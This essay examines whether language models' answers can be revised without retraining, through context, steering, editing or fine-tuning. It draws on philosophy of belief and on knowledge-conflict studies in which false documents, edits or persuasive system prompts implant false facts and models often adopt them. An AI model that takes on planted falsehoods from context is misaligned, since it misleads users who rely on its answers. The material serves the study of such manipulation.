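# Whether a trained model's outputs can be revised by instruction or evidence without retraining

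## What does it mean to revise a model's output without retraining?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. To train it, developers have it predict each next piece of an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to make the correct piece slightly more probable. After training, the weights normally stay the same for every user and every question until the developers train the model again.

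A model's answer can change while its weights stay the same. On 3 January 2026, a presidential decree moved Equatorial Guinea's capital from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz, according to allAfrica's *Le pays change de capitale, Ciudad de la Paz remplace Malabo*. A model whose training text stops in 2025 will most likely name Malabo as the capital. If the same model gets a news report of the decree with the question, it will probably name Ciudad de la Paz. It is not clear whether the model now treats the new capital as a fact or has only repeated a name from the report.

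### The model as a fixed function

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The network gives each earlier token a share based on its relevance to the current position, then adds up transformed versions of the earlier lists in those proportions. A feed-forward block then transforms the list at each position separately. Some researchers liken this block to a memory, in which some weights detect a pattern and others release the associated content. Very roughly, attention brings a pasted decree into the computation,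 and the feed-forward weights are one place where a trained-in "Malabo" might be stored.

Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Each run produces its own activations, whereas the weights are the same in every run.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole computation in two lines. If $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at one position after layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the last layer, then

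$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Each layer adds to a running total. LN then rescales the final total, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. In an invented example, if "Malabo" scores 3 points above "Ciudad", it is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable. If the news report moves "Ciudad" to 3 points above "Malabo", "Ciudad" becomes about 20 times as probable as "Malabo". Any revision without retraining changes the output by shifting such scores.

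An answer usually has several tokens, and each token joins the text from which the network computes the next. So the probability of a whole answer $y$, given an input $x$ and weights $\theta$, is a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the context, which Bansal and Agarwal (2026), in *Beyond the Parameters*, define as the sequence of tokens visible during generation. It includes the question, any instructions or documents, earlier turns of the conversation, and, for models that accept them, images. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from $\theta$ alone. In the example, "Malabo" is parametric knowledge, and it remains so after the move has made it wrong.

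With $\theta$ fixed, $p_\theta$ is a fixed function, so the same context gives the same probabilities. Two runs can still differ in wording because the software usually draws each token at random from the distribution, and a user can adjust how often it draws less likely tokens. This affects which answer is drawn but doesn't change $p_\theta$. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) hold both the weights and the drawing procedure constant, so that any difference must come from the prompt. Getting different probabilities from the same weights requires changing the context or the activations.

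### Routes that leave the weights alone

Most of the routes go through the context:

- an instruction, such as "for this quiz, treat Ciudad de la Paz as the capital";
- a stated fact, such as "the capital moved in January 2026", with nothing to back it;
- a document, such as the news agency report in Swissinfo's *Guinea Ecuatorial designa la Ciudad de la Paz como nueva capital administrativa*, which quotes the decree-law and the government's reasons for it (a user can paste the document in, or retrieval software can find and insert it);
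- worked examples, say ten questions about other countries, each followed by the city where the government now sits, so that the model continues the pattern, an effect that researchers call in-context learning;
- the model's own chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it writes before answering.

Chain of thought differs from the others in this list because the model supplies the added text itself. The product above shows why this text can still matter. If the model first writes that the report is more recent than its training text, that sentence is part of the context when it generates the answer.

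Activation steering changes a model's internal activations and leaves its context unchanged. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) describes it as replacing an activation vector $v$ with $v + m \cdot d$, where $d$ is a direction and $m$ sets the strength of the change. A common way to find $d$ is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, average the activations for each set at some layer, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding $m \cdot d$ with a positive $m$ during a later run shifts the output towards whatever distinguished the first set from the second. The paper treats worked examples as accumulating evidence for a concept, and steering as a change to the concept's probability before any evidence.

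Fine-tuning and model editing, by contrast, change $\theta$. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on new material. Model editing directly changes selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about one chosen fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes such an edit as changing the object linked to a subject. Here, the object linked to "the capital of Equatorial Guinea" would change from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz. If either method works, the model gives the new answer even when nothing in the context prompts it to.

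The two groups differ in whether the weights change, not in how fast the method works. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second network that turns a document into a small set of weight changes in under a second. A user might not notice the difference from pasting the document in, but the weights have changed. Test-time training, in which a system updates its weights while people are using it, also belongs to the group that changes weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an extension of learning into the period after release. The paper also describes memory systems that sit outside the model and persist from one session to the next. When such a system copies a saved note into a new conversation, only the context changes. A chatbot that seems to remember the decree a week later may have received the note again.

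### Four tests, and a capital that moved

A revision is of the right kind if the output changes where the added material gives reason for it to change, and stays the same where it gives none. A change in output is not enough, since even adding a comma to the question will shift some probability slightly. Large shifts can also be uninformative. Kim and colleagues ask models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, under several differently slanted prompts. One of their measures counts the sentence pairs that get different labels under different prompts. Another tests whether a prompt slanted towards contradiction raises the share of "contradiction" labels. This directional measure is clearly the better guide to what a prompt does, but a slanted prompt can shift the labels in the intended direction without containing any information about either sentence.

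We can test a revision by checking whether the answer changes, whether the answer's consequences change too, whether the revised answer holds under irrelevant pressure, and whether it lasts after the instruction or evidence is removed.

The answer test, which is the easy one, checks whether the model names Ciudad de la Paz when the news report is in its context. A pass shows that the report had an effect, but the model could pass just by copying the most prominent city name from the page.

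The consequences of a new fact are harder to copy than the fact itself. Malabo is on the island of Bioko, which people can reach only by plane or boat, according to allAfrica. Ciudad de la Paz is on the mainland, about 70 kilometres by road from the district of Mongomo. So a model that has incorporated the capital's move should give a new answer when a user asks whether someone in Mongomo could drive to the capital, even though the question names neither city. Slocum and colleagues test "generality" in this way. They train a model to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then ask it about temperature-related safety in commercial bakeries without mentioning the recipe.

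Some things should also stay the same. According to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea*, the ministries continue to operate from Malabo and Bata, the main city on the mainland. A model that sends a visitor with a ministry appointment to Ciudad de la Paz has carried the revision too far. (The same World Bank page calls Malabo the capital in one sentence and reports the decree in the next, so a model that receives it has a small conflict to sort out within a single document.)

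In the pressure test, the user objects, "Are you sure? Everybody knows it's Malabo." This adds no information about the decree, so the answer should stand. If the user instead produces a later decree that cancels the move, the answer should change back to Malabo. The test needs both cases, because a model that never changes its answer would pass the first for the wrong reason. Some objections fall between the two. "I live there, and it is still Malabo" is testimony and deserves a little weight.

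This makes the pressure test narrower than what Slocum and colleagues call robustness. In one of their trials, a second model debates the model with the implanted claim for four turns and points out contradictions that follow from the claim. The claim is false, so many of those arguments are presumably good. Resisting them shows that the claim is firmly in place, which is what the trial is meant to measure, but it hardly shows that the model weighs evidence well.

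That leaves persistence. Close the conversation, open a new one without the news report, and ask again. If $c$ is the report and $x$ the question, the model has gone from $p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ back to $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is exactly the function it was before anyone mentioned a decree, and Malabo returns. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, make the same point about the gains that models get from prompts and intermediate notes, which "disappear when the context tokens are gone". Their remedy, context distillation, trains the model to behave without the text as it did with it. In the notation of Charakorn and colleagues, the training looks for new weights $\theta_c$ that achieve

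$$\min_{\theta_c} \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c) \,\|\, p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Driving it to zero for one question would make the document unnecessary for that question; Charakorn and colleagues therefore prefer to train on many questions about the same document, to avoid overfitting to one.

Every method that leaves the weights unchanged fails the persistence test by construction. This includes steering, whose effect ends when the vector is no longer added. The failure shows where the information was held, but not how the model treated it while it was there. A model could handle the decree flawlessly in one conversation and retain none of it in the next. Whether passing any of these tests would amount to belief is a philosophical question, for which *Standards for Belief Representations in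 LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria.

### Instruction and evidence

An instruction tells the model what to do or what to assume, without giving any reason to believe the assumption. Evidence is text, data or images that bear on whether a claim is true. Both can lead to the same answers. A model given either the quiz instruction or the news report should name Ciudad de la Paz, and should also say that a driver from Mongomo can get there by road. Similarly, a physics student told to "assume there is no friction" can work out all the consequences correctly without believing that friction has disappeared.

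The instruction and the news report should have different effects once the assumption no longer applies. Suppose the user writes, "Leaving the quiz aside, what is the capital?" A model trained before 2026 that received only the instruction should go back to answering Malabo, because it has no reason to give any other answer. If the model received the news report, going back to Malabo would be a mistake. An experimenter who sees a model drop an answer therefore needs to know which of the two it received to interpret the result.

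Real prompts often mix instruction and evidence. A bare stated fact is testimony, and counts as evidence to the extent that the speaker is reliable. The system prompt, the standing text a developer places before a conversation, can contain a command and an argument in the same paragraph. When Slocum and colleagues try to implant false facts by prompting, they have another model write twenty system prompts, as convincing as it can make them, and keep the one that works best. A model given such a prompt could be obeying it or persuaded by it, and if the model plays along skilfully enough, its replies will be the same either way.

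For this reason, some researchers look at the model's activations as well as its replies. They often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations correlate with the property, but, as Ferrando and colleagues caution, it does not show that the model uses that information to produce its answer.

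## Why would resistance to evidence separate belief from architecture?

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one has an arrowhead at each end and the other has fins that open outwards, like the arms of a Y. The second line looks longer. Someone who measures the lines will believe they are equal, yet the second will still look longer. For over forty years, philosophers and psychologists have used this difference in response to evidence to separate what a mind believes from the fixed machinery it works with.

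### Processes that knowledge cannot reach

In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls a process cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs and goals can alter what it computes "in a semantically coherent way", meaning that the change bears some logical relation to what the person knows. Working out the cause of a noise is penetrable in this sense. If a neighbour mentions that she is having a piano delivered, the listener will explain a loud bang outside differently, in a way that fits the news. Pylyshyn argues that early vision, the stage that works out surfaces and three-dimensional shapes, is impenetrable.

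Many ways in which thinking affects seeing don't meet the requirement of a logical relation. Someone who expects a friend on the left of a crowd will look left, and so will see different things. Pylyshyn treats this as a shift of attention, which selects the input to early vision but doesn't change how early vision works. He also allows knowledge to enter after early vision, when a person identifies what is in view. Recognising a passer-by as Ms Jones can draw on anything one knows about her, including where she is supposed to be this week.

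Pylyshyn was arguing against a large body of experiments. From the late 1940s, Jerome Bruner and other psychologists had reported that hungry people see food more readily, that poor children overestimate the size of coins, and that people need a longer look to recognise a black ace of hearts than a normal card. Pylyshyn accepts that many such effects are real but places them before or after early vision, which makes his claim narrower than it first sounds. *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), a commentary on his article, objects that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that most rival theories are about. That seems right, so resistance in one stage tells us little about perception as a whole.

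In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed the later experiments and found that the same few pitfalls recurred. One is mistaking a change in judgement for a change in what people see. Another is that participants guess what the experimenter wants. In one case, people who wore a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper, but the effect disappeared when experimenters gave them a reason for wearing it that was unrelated to the hill, so the hill had probably looked the same all along. The same difficulty arises whenever an experimenter has only a subject's answers to go on, as with a language model.

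The opposite mistake is also possible. Edward (2011), in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions*, points out that knowledge could affect an experience without removing the illusion. For example, the lines might look slightly less unequal after someone measures them. A test that records only whether the illusion persists would miss this change.

Pylyshyn first proposed the criterion in *Computation and cognition* (1980), for a more general purpose. If thinking is a kind of computation, a theorist has to say which behaviour comes from the machine and which from the information it is using at the time. Otherwise the theorist can explain any result by adjusting whichever is convenient. Pylyshyn calls the mind's fixed capacities its functional architecture, and impenetrability is his test for them. If telling people something changes how they perform a function, in a way that makes sense given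 what they heard, the explanation has to mention their beliefs, and the function is not part of the architecture.

A closely related idea is Jerry Fodor's informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system can use only a limited store of information, even when the person knows much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* quotes Fodor as saying that the data available to perception are "considerably less than the organism may know". The measured length of the lines is not among those data. Encapsulation concerns which information a system can use, while penetrability concerns whether beliefs alter what it computes. Clarke (2020) argues that a system can be both penetrable and encapsulated, so evidence of penetration need not count against encapsulation. For instance, a belief might determine which of two systems runs, although neither can use the belief once it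 is running.

An encapsulated system can still contain information about the world. Pylyshyn distinguishes systems that access and use knowledge from systems with built-in constraints that reflect how the world usually is. For example, human vision tends to interpret shading as if light came from above. This assumption works well outdoors, but a person can't drop it after learning that the lamp is on the floor. The assumption affects what the person sees, but it isn't available to them as a premise they could question.

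### Stored information that is not belief

Grammar is a similar case outside vision. English speakers follow rules of syntax that they cannot state. In his 1978 paper *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stephen Stich calls the states behind such abilities subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. These states help produce beliefs, such as the belief that a sentence is badly formed, but Stich argues that they lack two features of beliefs. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness, and they are inferentially integrated, meaning they combine freely with one another to yield new conclusions.

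The two features usually go together, but a later post on the Brains blog, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a thought experiment in which only the first is present. Suppose a linguist can consciously judge that a certain syntactic principle holds, and believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. It is hard to say whether this linguist believes the principle. For a language model, the second feature is much easier to test than the first, because an experimenter can ask for the conclusion without settling whether the model is conscious of anything.

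Tamar Gendler's notion of alief covers states that are easier to see in behaviour. Her best-known example is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors step onto it, which shows they believe it will hold them, but they still tremble. Gendler describes an alief as an automatic, associative bundle of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, roughly "long way down, frightening, get back". An engineer's report on the strength of the glass would support the belief but probably do little to stop the trembling. Habit produces many aliefs and can also weaken them. A guide who crosses the walkway every day will presumably stop trembling because of the repeated crossings rather than any evidence about the glass.

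### Helton's argument

None of this yet shows that a belief must be open to revision. Some beliefs might simply be as stubborn as an illusion. Grace Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that they cannot be:

1. If someone believes a claim and has sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence against it, rationality obliges them to revise the belief.
2. If rationality obliges someone to revise a mental state, they can revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.
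3. So if someone believes a claim and has such evidence against it, they can revise the belief with the mechanisms and skills they already have.

A state that a person could not revise in this way is therefore not a belief. It may be a supposition, a pretence or a thought the person merely entertains. On this account, revising a belief means weakening it, suspending it or giving it up.

The first premise rests on everyday cases. A person who believes there is fruit on the table, and then sees an empty bowl, ought to change their mind. Other obligations can outweigh this rational obligation without removing it. Perhaps a mother owes it to her daughter to believe that the daughter didn't shoplift, whatever the surveillance footage shows. A common objection is that people cannot choose their beliefs, and so cannot have obligations about them. Helton replies that someone who hurts a friend ought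 to feel remorse, not just act remorseful, whether or not they can produce the feeling at will. People can also do many things involuntarily, such as fall asleep or recognise a voice.

For the second premise, Helton compares two people who look at a Mandarin text that contradicts something they believe. Only the one who reads Mandarin can be obligated to revise the belief. One could reply that the other person simply lacks the evidence, so Helton adds someone halfway through a long mathematical proof who has all the evidence needed for the conclusion but cannot draw it because they are at the limit of their mental capacity. Helton thinks this person is not obligated to draw the conclusion. The premise depends heavily on that verdict, and not everyone will share it. One could say instead that the person falls short of what rationality requires but has a perfect excuse. In that case obligation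 would not imply ability, and the argument would fail.

Helton limits the relevant ability in two ways. It has to be robust, so someone who translates a Mandarin sentence correctly by luck cannot read Mandarin. It also depends only on a person's mechanisms and skills, not on their other mental states. For example, a juror might dislike the defendant so much that he cannot give up the belief that the man is guilty while the dislike lasts. He still has the ability to revise the belief, since he would do so if the dislike went away, and he still ought to revise it.

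These limits matter because people often keep beliefs despite good evidence against them. If belief required people to revise, or even to be strongly inclined to, very few human states would qualify as beliefs. Helton's condition requires only the ability to revise, and she cites experiments in which people moderated their views when encouraged to consider contrary evidence. This makes the condition hard to test, because something may be blocking the ability even when a subject repeatedly fails to revise. An experimenter therefore has to look for the obstacle and remove it.

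A patient with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced their spouse, whatever evidence the family produces. Philosophers disagree about whether such a conviction is a belief, often because they disagree about how strongly believers tend to follow the evidence. Helton would instead ask whether the patient is able to revise the conviction in response to evidence. It is not a belief if none of the patient's present skills could weaken it, but it may be one if it weakens when a therapist goes through the evidence or when severe anxiety passes, because the patient then had the ability all along.

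Helton's hardest case is hypothetical. Sheryl has good evidence that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. Then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to revise this one view. The market moves to Sundays and friends repeatedly tell her so, but she still turns up to shop every Friday. She sincerely asserts that the market is on Fridays, acts on it and reasons from it. Helton accepts that, on her account, Sheryl doesn't believe the market is on Fridays.

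Helton argues in defence that assertion, action and inference can all occur without belief. She describes a girl in a novel who believes the terrible truth about her uncle and copes with it by maintaining a long, elaborate fantasy that he is a vampire. The comparison doesn't help much, because Sheryl has no second view underneath the first. It is also odd to say that a lesion turned Sheryl's belief into a pretence when it changed nothing she did or said until the market moved. Helton calls her account "moderately revisionary". It has a lot to recommend it as a proposal about how to use the word "belief", but I suspect most readers will feel that it gets Sheryl wrong as a description of how people already use the word.

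The same pattern of argument could also imply that nobody has any beliefs. If people ought to form beliefs on good evidence, it would seem to follow that they can. But some psychological evidence suggests that people believe by default whatever they entertain, which would mean they can't meet this norm. Helton concludes that there is no such norm for forming beliefs. The norm for revising beliefs avoids this problem because people do seem able to revise a wide range of their views, so the argument depends partly on psychology.

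### If only dispositions matter

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that believing something is only a matter of having the right dispositions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed, among other things, to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them, and to think less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in a pair. Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion. Some brain mechanism makes a person extraverted, but anyone with the same pattern of behaviour and feeling would be just as extraverted, whatever the mechanism. Likewise, an alien with a completely different brain could find the dungarees hideous. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) similarly treats belief as a "shallow" concept, one that depends little on how a system works inside.

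Some philosophers find this unscientific and want to define belief by its underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel answers that if we based the definition on mechanisms found in humans, we would have a theory of human belief, and we would be deciding whether aliens and machines have beliefs before examining them.

On this account, we can't quickly conclude from how a model is built that it has no beliefs. Resistance to evidence still matters, because how someone responds to evidence is itself a disposition. Sheryl has most of the pattern but lacks one important part. Schwitzgebel treats subjects with a mixed pattern as in-between cases, which seems a better verdict on her than simply denying that she believes.

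### Learned states and revisable states

Whether a system learned a state and whether information can now revise it are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur. The contrast between belief and architecture can wrongly suggest that beliefs are learned and architecture is innate or designed.

| | Information can revise it now | Information cannot revise it now |
|---|---|---|
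| **Learned** | A person's belief that Missoula is the capital of Montana. A model's answer "Malabo", if a report of the decree changes it. | An adult's inability to hear a contrast between sounds that their first language lacks, even after an explanation. The list of numbers that a trained network assigns to the token "Malabo" when it enters. |
| **Not learned** | An infant's expectation that solid objects don't pass through each other, if it is innate: an adult can accept that a hologram is an exception. A date that a developer types into a model's system prompt, if a newer newspaper overrides it. | The blind spot in each eye. The rule that attention in a language model reaches only earlier positions in the text. |

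The Müller-Lyer illusion may be partly learned. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues found that its strength varied a great deal between societies, and suggested that growing up among straight walls and square corners makes people more susceptible. Findings from that period had little effect on the philosophical debate. *Diachronic Penetrability* (2013) uses neglected results on the illusion to argue against Fodor, who had defended the view that observation can be free of theory. If Segall was right, years of experience can shape how the lines look, although no adult can quickly change how they look by measuring them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's test relies only on the fact that measuring the lines doesn't quickly change how they look.

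A language model gives the clearest examples of learned states that information cannot reach, because training stops and the weights then stay fixed. Take a toy network that has to choose between "Malabo" and "Ciudad de la Paz". It gives "Malabo" an advantage of

$$s = w_0 + w_c\, c$$

where $w_0$ is a default that training has set, $w_c$ is a learned weight, and $c$ describes any statement in the context: $+1$ if it names Malabo as the capital, $-1$ if it names Ciudad de la Paz, and $0$ if there is none. Suppose $w_0 = 3$. If $w_c = 6$, a statement in favour of Ciudad de la Paz brings $s$ to $3 - 6 = -3$, and the answer changes. If $w_c = 0$, then $s = 3$ whatever the statement says.

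Training will tend to push $w_c$ towards $0$ if the statements in the training data have nothing to do with the correct answers. A designer could get the same result by leaving out the connection. The two networks would give identical outputs for every input, so their outputs could not show which one had learned to ignore the statements. Further training cannot add the connection the designer left out, but training on better data could give the other network a useful $w_c$. Real models have billions of weights, and correcting the same network may change its output on one fact but not on another.

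An output is architecture-like if it stays the same whatever the model is told, whether because of the model's design or its learned weights. It is belief-like if it changes in response to relevant evidence but not irrelevant pressure, and if the outputs that follow from it change too. An output can easily be neither, for example if it changes under irrelevant pressure.

### Applying the standards to language models

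Helton wrote about human psychology, but her distinctions also fit a trained model well. The weights correspond to mechanisms and skills. Fine-tuning a model until it accepts a correction is like sending someone on a Mandarin course. It shows that the model can acquire the ability to accept the correction, but not whether it already had that ability. A system prompt that tells the model to insist on Malabo is more like the juror's dislike. If the model accepts the news report once that instruction is removed, it had the ability all along.

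It is less clear what would have the beliefs. If it is the weights alone, no conversation revises a belief, because conversations don't change the weights. It makes more sense to attribute beliefs to the model running with a particular context, since only a running model gives answers.

The first premise transfers less well to language models. Helton bases rational obligations on what a person's beliefs reveal about how much that person cares about truth. If a language model cares about nothing, it has no obligations of this kind, and on her argument it can have no beliefs that evidence counts against, even if it updates smoothly. Anyone who wants to keep revisability as a standard for models needs another reason, and Schwitzgebel supplies one. People ascribe beliefs largely to predict what someone will do and infer, and a large part of that is how the person would respond to new information.

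A person looking at the Müller-Lyer lines can report both that they are equal and that one looks longer, so the information clearly got through. A model that keeps answering "Malabo", however, may never have taken in the report. For this reason, Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, asks models that accept images both which line is longer and which looks longer.

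*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four standards for deciding whether a model's internal state counts as a belief representation. As Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise them in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the state must track the truth (accuracy), be logically and semantically consistent with other states (coherence), be readable by the same method across different subjects (uniformity), and guide the model's outputs (use). None of the standards explicitly requires revision. A state that tracked the truth during a conversation would have to change when good evidence arrived, but a researcher who checks accuracy only on settled facts could find that a state meets all four standards even though no evidence can change it.

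Current methods struggle to meet even the existing standards. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to recognise true statements from a model's activations, but the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those same statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that only correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. The model's output probabilities aren't an easy substitute because, as Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street point out, the probability of a string of tokens is not a degree of confidence in a claim. A model can give "Malabo" a low probability just because it was about to write "The capital is Malabo" instead.

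Schwitzgebel's own standard for machines can be applied without examining their internals. He defines belief\* as the behavioural part of belief, leaving out consciousness. A language model believes\* a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked, often relies on it where it is relevant, rarely denies it or professes ignorance, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless new evidence against the claim appears. This last condition directly rules out dispositions that shift without such evidence, but it rules out Sheryl's rigidity only by implication.

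Schwitzgebel found that opposite fault common in the models he tried. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes reversed itself. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, worked through the atomic numbers, and ended the same reply with cobalt, which is correct. Newer models have since replaced both, so these slips are poor evidence about current ones. Still, the breakfast question gave no reason for the reversal, so by Pylyshyn's definition it isn't penetration, just as seeing something else after turning one's head isn't. Millière and Buckner report a similar worry from Simon Goldstein and Levinstein, who think that models may well represent the world but doubt that states which shift so much with the prompt are stable enough to be beliefs.

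Millière and Buckner describe sceptics who think that ascribing beliefs to a language model is a category error. They also describe the opposite view, from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that anyone who says a model answered a question is already committed to its having beliefs. Either view would settle the matter for all of a model's outputs without a test, whereas Schwitzgebel's standard allows different verdicts for different claims. He thought that the models of early 2025 were already stable and inferentially competent on widely shared facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, and that belief\* was a reasonable description there but not for the waffles. He expects no sharp line between the two kinds of case.

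## How far does a contradicting document change a factual answer?

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write thousands of short, false but believable passages. One claims that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, and cites an official government website and a royal palace as evidence. They tested whether a language model would give up an answer as secure as Paris when the context contained such a passage. A clash between the context and a model's parametric knowledge is called a knowledge conflict.

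### How the experiment works

The experimenter asks the model a question with nothing else in the context and records the answer. The experimenter then asks the same question again, this time preceded by a document that supports a different answer. The second answer can match the first, the document, or neither.

Xie and colleagues add two checks. A separate model confirms that each passage really supports its answer. They also show the tested model its own earlier explanation and drop the question if the answer changes, since that answer was never firm. They then compute the memorization ratio, a measure they take from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*:

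$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here $f_m$ is how often the model gives its trained answer and $f_c$ is how often it gives the document's. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model keeps its trained answer on 20, adopts the document's on 50, and says something else on 30. The ratio $f_m/(f_m+f_c)$ is 20/70, or 29%, which excludes the 30 other answers.

The documents are usually false, because a false answer is easy to tell apart from the one the model learned in training. Following the document therefore looks like a failure, even though a model often has no way to check what it is given. A model that corrects "Malabo" after reading a genuine report of the decree could also abandon a correct answer after reading a forged report.

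### Why the early results disagreed

Longpre and colleagues (2021) made their false documents by swapping names. One altered passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still named Germany as the enemy. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time in the 2021 study and followed the document about 96% of the time in the 2023 study.

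Longpre and colleagues report that a model trained on a general set of questions went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% on questions about people, places and works when it saw only two false passages. Across all eight models, the ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%.

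Much of the gap probably comes from how coherent the false documents were. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage supporting the old answer. Xie and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. They tested the same models on passages with a swapped name and on passages ChatGPT had written from scratch. The models tended to keep their answers when a name had been swapped and to abandon them when ChatGPT had written the whole passage. Larger models also kept their answers after a name swap more often than smaller ones from the same series, perhaps because they are better at detecting the inconsistency.

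Coherence can't be the whole explanation, because how much a model relies on a document also depends on its training. Longpre and colleagues studied systems that they had fine-tuned to answer from a retrieved passage, and the passages used in training didn't always contain the answer. When they trained on passages that did, the models almost stopped answering from memory. Adding name-swapped examples to the training data cut the memorization ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions the model had trained on. In the toy network from the previous section, these changes amount to training a larger $w_c$.

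Unlike a swapped name, the passages that ChatGPT wrote also supply invented reasons. To see how much the reasons matter, Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its trained answer and one contradicting it. ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the contradicting passage down to its bare answer, the rate fell to 18.8%. Cutting down the supporting passage instead made almost no difference.

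### One false sentence in several set-ups

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier researchers compared different situations as if they were the same. The study tests five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a collection built from Wikidata facts such as who directed a film. Each false document is one sentence that states a different answer of the same type, drawn at random.

The study distinguishes three situations, or "regimes". In the first, the model sees only the document. In the second, its own earlier answer competes with the document. In the third, the instruction specifies which source to use. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence, with two versions each of the second and third situations.

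| What the model receives | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Document alone:** the false sentence, then the question | 99.1 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 84.7 | 96.0 |
| **Reminder:** "You said" and its earlier answer, then the false sentence and the question, all in one message | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 70.0 | 80.2 |
| **Commitment:** the question and its own answer as an earlier exchange, then "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again | 85.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.5 | 53.4 |
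| **Document only:** an instruction to answer only from the document and ignore prior knowledge | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Own knowledge:** a warning that the document may contain errors, and an instruction to use its own knowledge instead | 7.6 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 70.8 |

The first three rows and a round of questions without any document took 8,970 model calls. The last two rows cover 100 of the questions and took another 1,000 calls, for a total of 9,970.

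With the document alone, Claude followed the false sentence on all but about four of the 450 questions. The sentence names no source and gives no reasons, so a document evidently doesn't have to be persuasive when nothing competes with it. It may be enough that nothing in the document supports the old answer. But Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence, so the evidence that it matters still comes mainly from Xie and colleagues' comparison.

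Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the document about 14 percentage points less often once their own answers stood earlier in the conversation. Those answers add no information about who directed the film, so this drop doesn't look like a response to evidence. Jeripity Venkata attributes it to the structure of the conversation, since a reminder within a single message had much less effect on these two models. But the wording changed too. Only the commitment version announces that a new source disagrees, and that warning could account for some of the drop. (A user who objects without offering any source is a different case.)

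Xie and colleagues found a similar effect when they supplied the competing answer in a passage. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% with two contradicting passages, but 65.4% with one contradicting and one supporting passage. The order of the passages also mattered, although order is no evidence of which is true. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second, while GPT-4's barely changed.

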